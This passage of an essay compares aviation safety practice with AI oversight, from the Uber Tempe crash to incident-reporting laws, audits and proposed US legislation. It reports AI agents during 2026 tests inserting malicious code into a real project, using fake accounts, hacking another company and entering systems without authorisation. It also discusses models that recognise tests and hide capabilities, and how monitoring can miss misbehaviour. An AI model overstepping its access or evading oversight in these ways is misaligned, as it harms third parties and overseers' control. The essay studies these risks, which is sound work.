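| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system planned to steer around her |
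| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ended; the system sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The sensors worked, but the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to calculate a path, it predicted that she would travel along a lane. Uber's engineers also had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

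The car had enough room to stop. Its radar first detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away. At 44 mph, under the braking limits Uber had set, the car would have needed about 41 metres to stop, including 25 metres while the brakes built up to full force.

Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently.

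Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The organisational findings were as serious as the technical ones. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It had trained its operators to expect people crossing mid-block, so it knew about a hazard that its software could not handle. It had also removed the second operator from each car, leaving one person to do more of the monitoring alone.

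The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber banned phone use and had a camera pointing at her, but managers rarely checked the recordings. In less than a year they had caught 18 other operators breaking the phone rule; they dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times.

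Uber made many changes before the NTSB finished its report. By the time testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had moved its radar to a different frequency, which allowed Volvo's emergency braking to stay on. The software could now predict that a pedestrian might cross mid-block, and it kept an object's history when it reclassified the object. Uber also put a second operator back in each car. In November 2019 the NTSB made six recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and an association of state vehicle authorities. It asked Arizona, for example, to have experts review a company's safety plan before allowing tests on public roads.

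### Who took the blame

In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB published its findings, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The next year prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. No Uber engineer or manager faced charges. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

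Many people contributed to the crash. Different employees may have written the code that discarded Herzberg's tracking history, chosen the one-second delay, disabled Volvo's automatic braking and removed the second operator, and each could say that another safeguard should have prevented it. When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands."

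When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it often takes the blame, even though they may have had little control over what it did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

Elish's idea fits the outcome in Tempe better than it fits the operator's conduct. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the collision, so Vasquez did have a part in the death. But the NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Uber's system depended on operators' constant attention, but the company did little to make sure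 they stayed attentive.

Critics also disagree about the NTSB's wording. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website about human factors in accidents, objects that this blames the operator despite everything else in the report. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasized the company's role more, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). Anyone who reads only the probable cause would miss most of that chain, so a report that avoids legal blame can still influence whom the public blames.

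Aviation has a partial answer to the problem of many hands. US airlines must name an accountable executive, who is responsible for the company's safety management system regardless of who makes a particular mistake. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system of its own. Naming an executive gives someone senior a reason to ask why nobody is checking the videos, though it doesn't prove that this person caused an accident.

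The same risk exists wherever a law or a company relies on human oversight. If a tired nurse accepts a dangerous ranking from the hospital program described earlier, the hospital could point out that she had an override button. Investigators would need to ask how many rankings she had to check that night, how often the program had been right before, and who decided that one nurse was enough.

### Recorders and reporting duties for AI

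In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot or autonomous system carry an "ethical black box", a recorder that logs its sensor readings, actions and relevant information about its internal state. They and their colleagues have since drafted an open standard for these recorders in social robots and practised investigating invented accidents.

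Uber's car already recorded most of this because its developers needed the data, but NTSB investigators depended on Uber to supply the records and play them back. A standard format would let outsiders read a recording without the company's help, which matters more if the company is uncooperative or has gone out of business.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These rules take effect with the Act's other high-risk duties. Unlike flight data, a machine-learning model's logs can show its inputs and outputs but don't always show why it produced those outputs.

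Several public databases list AI incidents. The editors of the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, work largely from news reports, and the OECD runs a monitor that scans the news automatically. Both help developers learn what has gone wrong elsewhere, but their operators cannot demand a company's logs or interview its engineers. The number of incidents they list also depends partly on what journalists choose to cover.

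Legal reporting duties can reach further. In June 2021 the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Three other laws cover AI outside transport:

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, including deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
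| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents involving the most powerful models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving the most powerful models | 72 hours |

Article 73 defines harm most broadly, covering rights as well as injuries, so a hiring tool that discriminates illegally could cause a serious incident. The two state laws concentrate on catastrophic risks and would not cover an ordinary hiring tool. Article 73 will probably apply to little until the high-risk rules start.

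These duties differ from aviation's arrangement in two ways. Under Article 73 the provider investigates its own system, although until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry. The report also goes to an authority that can take action against the provider, so the company has a reason to have lawyers write it. This is closer to the FAA's first reporting scheme than to NASA's. Because reporting is a legal duty, a company also takes a risk by not reporting, but only if someone else is likely to discover the incident.

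AI developers have no established equivalent of NASA's scheme, which pilots usually use to report their own mistakes. California protects some AI employees who report serious dangers, but this protection is for whistleblowers, who usually accuse an employer rather than admit a mistake of their own. An engineer who nearly released a model with a broken filter might be glad to warn others, but has nowhere outside the company to do so safely.

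*Taking Off with AI* (Bondi-Kelly et al., 2023), a paper led by researchers at MIT, proposes bringing more of aviation's system into healthcare. It argues that regulators should use reports of mistakes to improve the rules, people throughout healthcare should have incentives to report failures openly, and clinicians should train repeatedly in working with AI. Healthcare is a promising place to start because doctors and nurses are licensed and many hospitals already collect reports of errors. But a patient may get worse for many reasons, so a doctor might never suspect the software.

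### How investigators examined a test incident

An incident in July 2026 shows how harm from AI can be investigated without a dedicated investigator. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was running a cybersecurity test with internet access. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test. AISI found no resulting harm.

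According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 test runs with automated searches and expert readers, and found unauthorised actions in ten. Before publishing the report, they told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and inform the users the agent had contacted.

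AISI published this first account on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem, and included its own mistakes. It had allowed internet access without reconsidering the risk as models improved, had given some agents faulty instructions, and had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. It promised tighter network controls and live monitoring. AISI (2026) says it investigated the model's part in the incident alongside this security work.

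AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October, but they had shared their findings during the work. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted copies.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, explain AISI's main method. The agent's software periodically summarises its work so far, so the researchers could restart a run from a summary:

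1. They produced a summary of the run from just before a key action.
2. They edited it to add information, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test.
3. They let the model continue, with a simulator supplying realistic responses so that nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the same situation.
5. They compared its actions with its answers, using different combinations of up to 16 edits and several other models.

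AI investigators can come close to returning a model to the moment of an incident with one fact changed, which helps them separate possible causes. Air accident investigators can't do this with the original crew, though they can put other pilots in a simulator. The AI method is weaker if a model recognises the simulation and behaves differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left one model, GPT-6 Astra, out of this part of their analysis for that reason.

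XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found less of the behaviour in newer models but interpreted this differently. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Publishing both analyses let outsiders see the disagreement.

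AISI and Anthropic investigated quickly and with unusual openness, but neither was independent, because AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside AISI's analysis, and AISI was giving transcripts to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an outside review.

An outside review's independence depends on its contract. When METR reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage from the review, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions, but the reviewers saw only the company's own report. In aviation, Boeing cannot block or edit an NTSB report, and the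 NTSB can use legal powers to obtain evidence.

METR has a broader agreement covering four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic says METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended if both sides agree.

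Those four incidents also show why investigators shouldn't stop at a first account. In July, Anthropic described three of them as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed an incident from January, which staff found in August while collecting files for METR.

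### Harms that nobody notices

Police reached the crash in Tempe about six minutes after it happened, but many harms from AI go uninvestigated, as when job applicants don't know that a program rejected them.

A program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care shows how long such a harm can stay hidden. Its developers had used past medical costs to estimate medical need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues discovered this in 2019 by comparing the records of nearly 50,000 patients. They calculated that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Patients who missed out would have had no way to notice, because they continued to receive ordinary care.

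Often no single organisation has enough data to see the pattern. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants from group A and 30% from group B. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard statistical test, an investigator needs about this many qualified applicants from each group:

7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The company in the earlier example had 30 qualified applicants from group B. If it hired once a year, it would need nearly ten years of records to find the problem, but the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months. Investigators could find it much sooner by combining records from ten or more employers that use the same tool.

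As well as learning from crashes and self-reported mistakes, many airlines analyse data from ordinary flights to find hard landings or unusually steep approaches that nobody reported. An AI regulator could require something similar, such as regular checks of a random sample of decisions, including rejections. Anthropic did this when it extended its search to about 481 million transcripts, though it was looking for signs of internet access, which are easier to recognise than unfair decisions.

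That difference limits the comparison with aviation. An airline knows how hard a landing should be, but someone has to reread an application to judge whether a hiring tool was wrong, and two recruiters may disagree. Even if investigators prove that the tool is biased, they may be unable to say which applicants would otherwise have got a job. This makes it difficult to compensate individuals, although a regulator can still order the company to change the tool.

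A reporting duty alone could discourage companies from looking for incidents, because Article 73's deadlines start only once a provider knows about one. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use. But an employer often holds the records that would reveal a hiring tool's mistakes, and may not want to share them with the tool's provider. A power to collect records from many employers would probably help more with unnoticed harms than a shorter reporting deadline would.

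## Does the aviation approach work for general-purpose AI models?

Aviation certification starts from a list of what each system must do and what would happen if it failed. Developers can write this list for a hiring tool or a runway camera because each has one job. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind Claude and ChatGPT, lack this starting point because users decide what to use them for, and developers specify few of those uses.

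AI developers rely on tests of what a model can do, long written arguments that the remaining risk is low, and reviews by outsiders. Some members of the US Congress want to add a regulator that can block a model. These arrangements copy aviation's institutions more than its engineering evidence, which is much harder to reproduce.

### What certification takes for granted

Aircraft engineers grade a failure by what the failing part does. If a language model overstates a drug dose by a factor of ten in a crime novel, the mistake has no effect on safety, but the same mistake in a hospital's prescribing software could kill someone. The same model can be used for both, so it has no severity grade of its own, and without one nobody can say how rigorous its development should have been. A regulator could assume the most dangerous use and demand level A, but regulators have no agreed method for applying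 that level, even to a small neural network with one function.

The conditions of use are just as open-ended. The runway camera had to cover 390,625 combinations of eight conditions with five levels each. A 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible forms, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

Developers also connect models to web browsers and other companies' systems, so what a model can affect depends partly on who set it up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real systems, all during tests built by one evaluation partner. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on.

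Engineers have studied metal fatigue and worn wiring for decades, so they can estimate how often a motor will fail and look for weaknesses it shares with its backup. They know much less about why a language model becomes misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers or users didn't intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that experiments can't fully explain why such behaviour emerges and that researchers can't confidently prevent it.

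Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Unlike a motor on a test bench, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use.

Aircraft also change more slowly than AI models. The MAX 7 took more than eight years to certify, and airlines may fly it for decades. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but by August the company had to assess the more capable Mythos 5. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and people start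 using it differently.

Finally, AI incidents are harder to notice than the loss of an airliner. Anthropic took seven months to find one of its four incidents. It also discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents to 481 million transcripts, a first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found no other incident as serious, but it depended on Claude's judgement to detect its own misbehaviour.

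### Do AI companies lose enough when something goes wrong?

Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) examined whether competition would push aviation companies into using AI before it was safe. Hunt interviewed people in the industry and found little evidence of this, according to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020). Airlines have thin profit margins and could save money through automation, yet companies were using AI mainly to predict maintenance, plan routes and advise people. Military aviation was even more cautious. Hunt described a gentle "race to the top" in safety standards.

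Aviation companies are cautious partly because crashes are so expensive. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing faced huge payments, lost business and lasting damage to its reputation. A crash also scares passengers away from flying in general, so companies avoid competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. Slow approval further discourages companies from developing new automation, because they must wait years for a return.

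Passengers can be demanding because flying is so safe. The University of North Dakota estimates that a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline is less than 1 in 98 million.

However, the MAX also shows that this incentive is not always enough. Boeing stood to lose just as much in 2016, but immediate sales outweighed the prospect of a distant loss. It was trying to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and it still let MCAS depend on one sensor.

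The makers of general-purpose models probably have a weaker reputational incentive to prevent harm than airlines do. Passengers know which airline they are flying with, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model helped the attacker, and may not be a customer of the company that made it. Publicity still has some effect. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, after an agent it was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

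Competition can discourage AI companies from pausing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a critic's complaint that Anthropic had abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that it needed the flexibility. Amodei also describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company shows its rivals how to build AI responsibly, and says this works much better if the company is at the frontier. This gives Anthropic a safety argument for keeping up with its rivals, which makes a long pause harder to justify. Hunt also describes a race to the top, but one in which all the competitors answer to regulators who can ground their aircraft.

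### Testing what a model can do

Developers can't calculate how often a general-purpose model will cause a catastrophe, and catastrophes are too rare for testing to measure the rate. Instead, developers often argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause one. Evaluators check this claim by giving the model very hard tasks.

Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

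But the tasks were meant to show quickly what Mythos 5 could not do, and they were too easy for that. METR had to combine the results with past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, and it said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

Unlike an aircraft test, this kind of test provides evidence of safety when the model fails, so the evidence disappears as models improve. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research no longer distinguished between strong models, because the models did too well on them.

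### Safety frameworks and risk reports

Most leading developers have written a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks list dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each and describe the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Crossing a threshold can also lead a developer to pause work. X-Risk Daily reported that OpenAI paused parts of the development of a model called Astra in August 2026 after internal tests placed it above the "critical" level for cybersecurity.

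But the developer also writes the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. The new versions may be better, but an aircraft manufacturer can't change the definition of "catastrophic" from one aircraft to the next.

The risk reports are a form of assurance case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of acting in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for future obligations and published it with reviews by METR and by Anthropic's own staff.

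The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight claims, which in simpler words are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in some situations, and that nobody has noticed, would probably do little harm.
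5. If the problems in claims 2 and 4 did start to lead to a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent it.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the problem in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. There is little risk that somebody deliberately built misalignment into a model.

Writing the argument down this way lets a critic attack one claim at a time, which is what Holloway wanted for aviation software. It also lets the critic look for a single cause that would defeat several protections that look separate, like the leak that reaches both elevator computers. For example, if a model could recognise tests and hide its capabilities, claim 1 would be false, the tests supporting claim 3 would be unreliable, and the monitoring behind claims 5 and 6 might miss the misbehaviour.

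Anthropic acknowledges much of this. It lists limitations of the argument, including that models may have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous traits may appear suddenly as models get larger.

### What METR found

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in its August report, up from "very low" in the previous one. In their October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed that "low" was the best guess for the company's models as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

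This kind of agreement does not last long. A regulator might approve a small drone because it is too light to hurt anyone, but that reason would not apply to a heavier one.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also concluded from examples left out of the public version that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. METR (2026) had made a similar criticism earlier, when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

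An aviation authority could refuse approval on those grounds, without having to prove that the design was dangerous. METR could only publish its opinion.

METR saw much more of Anthropic's private data when preparing *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

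Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind a second document from the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

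The public doesn't see most of Boeing's technical data, so secrecy alone doesn't make oversight of AI models worse than oversight of aircraft. But the FAA can withhold a certificate until it is satisfied, so the public has less need to check the evidence for aircraft.

Since 15 October, six METR staff have had almost the same access to Anthropic's internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessors. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Amodei proposed such an arrangement in September, comparing it to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

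Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR is small, some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can end its access. METR disclosed the social ties and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies. Gyges wrote before the six staff began work. Their access answers part of the complaint, but an outside check also needs authority, which METR lacks. Authority is not enough without access and the staff to use it, since the FAA had authority over Boeing and still missed the danger of MCAS, partly because it had too few staff to understand the design.

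### How much confidence an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues want specialist auditors to use private information to check developers' safety claims and practices. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much readers can rely on an audit's result. AAL-1 describes the best current practice, and they recommend it for all developers of frontier systems, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most advanced. They suggest that the leading companies aim for AAL-2 soon. At this level, auditors see more private information, depend less on what the company tells them and look at risks across the whole company.

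AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Despite their similar name, these levels serve a different purpose from aviation's development assurance levels. Aviation assigns Level A when a failure could be catastrophic, and the level determines how thoroughly the developer must work. AAL-4 would instead show the public how sure an auditor is. A model with the most dangerous uses could therefore be audited at the lowest level, which aviation rules are designed to prevent.

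The proposal deals with rapid change by attaching conditions to every finding. An auditor might state that a conclusion holds only while the company keeps a particular monitoring system switched on. If the company removed the system, the finding would lapse automatically. To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before staff can move between auditors and AI companies. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as already happens with financial auditors in the United States. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could otherwise become a checkbox exercise.

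### Proposals for approval and outside testing

Three proposals in Congress would give the US government some of the powers over AI that the FAA has over aviation. None had become law by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

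Amodei outlined his own legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause in AI development.

| Proposal | Distinctive provisions | Closest feature of aviation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | The FAA's power to ground aircraft |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Certification of a new type of aircraft |
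| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | FAA supervision of a manufacturer's work; lawsuits after a crash |
| Amodei's plan | Compulsory risk assessments; outside testing; evaluators inside companies; a government power to block risky training; a wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next | System safety assessment; independent findings of compliance; permits for test flights |

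The FRONTIER Act would give a regulator FAA-like power to block a model as too dangerous, but without a rule like the FAA's section 25.1309 defining in advance what that means. The MONITOR Act comes closest to certification, but its approvals would be only as reliable as the tests they are based on.

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would work inside companies, as Boeing's delegated staff did, but they would work for the government. That would reduce the pressure that investigators found on Boeing employees, provided the government could recruit enough people who understand the models. The draft has one Republican supporter. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, by which time developers may have replaced their models several times.

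Aviation has a rough equivalent to blocking a training run. A US manufacturer needs an experimental certificate before it can fly a prototype, because a test flight, unlike a drawing, can hurt people on the ground. AI models can also do damage before release, as the incidents at AISI and Anthropic showed.

Amodei suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successor. Regulators once required something similar for twin-engine airliners, which had to build up a service record before airlines could fly them on routes far from an airport. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter wait of 14 days before it uses each new frontier model in capabilities research. Neither period is long enough to rule out rare failures, but staff could find some common ones.

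### Could approval make things worse?

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means companies shaping regulation to suit themselves. Compulsory assessments would take up a larger share of small developers' budgets. If an assessment cost $10 million, it would add 1% to the budget of a company spending $1 billion on a model, but 50% to that of a company spending $20 million.

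An earlier draft bill from Anthropic partly supports the critics. Mowshowitz describes it as based on the FRONTIER Act, with some tougher provisions and some looser ones. It would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than no bill. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

Legislators can limit the burden by applying the rules only to the most capable models. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would not have to repeat that model's assessment. This protects most small companies, but not a new competitor trying to reach the frontier. The danger of regulatory capture is also a reason to have legislators and independent experts write the rules, rather than to have no rules.

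Rules could also preserve poor methods. The FAA took more than 20 years to finish reforming its safety assessment rules, and AI developers would outgrow a test much sooner. Cotra worries that people are discussing verification and audits too early, because companies seldom make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or disprove. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop standards from it.

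In aviation, the law usually sets the required result and leaves the methods to guidance, which is easier to replace. This works when people can tell whether the result has been achieved. For general-purpose models, a law could require a "low" risk of catastrophe. But METR and Anthropic can agree on the word "low" and still disagree about whether the evidence shows that the risk is low.

The most serious objection is that approval could create false confidence. If METR isn't sure that current methods would detect a higher risk, a government certificate based on the same methods would be no more reliable, though many people would trust it more. Hospitals and banks might drop their own checks on a model because it had been certified.

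A regulator could grant permission that states its level of assurance, lists what the evaluators could not rule out, and expires when the model changes. Refusing to certify any model would not solve the problem, because companies will release models anyway, based on the same evidence. The regulator would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. No frontier model could pass if developers had to prove safety to aviation's standard, but a regulator that had to prove danger would have less power than the FAA and would often act too late.

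### Certifying the use or the organisation

Regulators can avoid part of the difficulty by certifying a model for a specific use instead of certifying it by itself. The FAA approves software as part of an aircraft or a piece of equipment, and can grade it because it knows what the software is for. If a hospital uses a language model only to rank emergency patients, the system has a defined function, so engineers can list the ways it could fail, set limits and run several thousand realistic trials. The EU's rules for high-risk AI take roughly this approach.

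Developers could reuse some evidence from one use to the next. The FAA's 2004 guidance on reusable software components allows a supplier's evidence about a component to count towards later approvals, but each company that installs the component must still show that it suits the new system. Similarly, a model's developer could supply test results and a list of known weaknesses, while the hospital's supplier tested the ranking program as a whole. That supplier would need the developer to keep the same version of the model available, or it would have to repeat its tests after every update.

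Approving uses wouldn't have prevented the incidents at AISI and Anthropic, because the models were being tested and had no approved use to depart from. It also does little about criminals, who don't apply for approval. For these risks, it makes more sense to examine the organisation that trains and runs the model. The FAA does this in aviation, where it checks a manufacturer's production system as well as its designs.

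Brundage and colleagues recommend examining the whole company, including its computer security, how it uses AI internally and who makes its safety decisions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of part of this approach, in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In separate work at Anthropic, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An inspector can check whether a company has fixed weaknesses like these without first settling how to measure misalignment.

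Approving the organisation has limits as well. A company can have excellent procedures and still build a dangerous model, just as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that a hiring tool is fair. Once the company publishes a model's weights, it also loses control of it, and no regulator can recall every downloaded copy the way the FAA could ground every MAX in the United States with one order.
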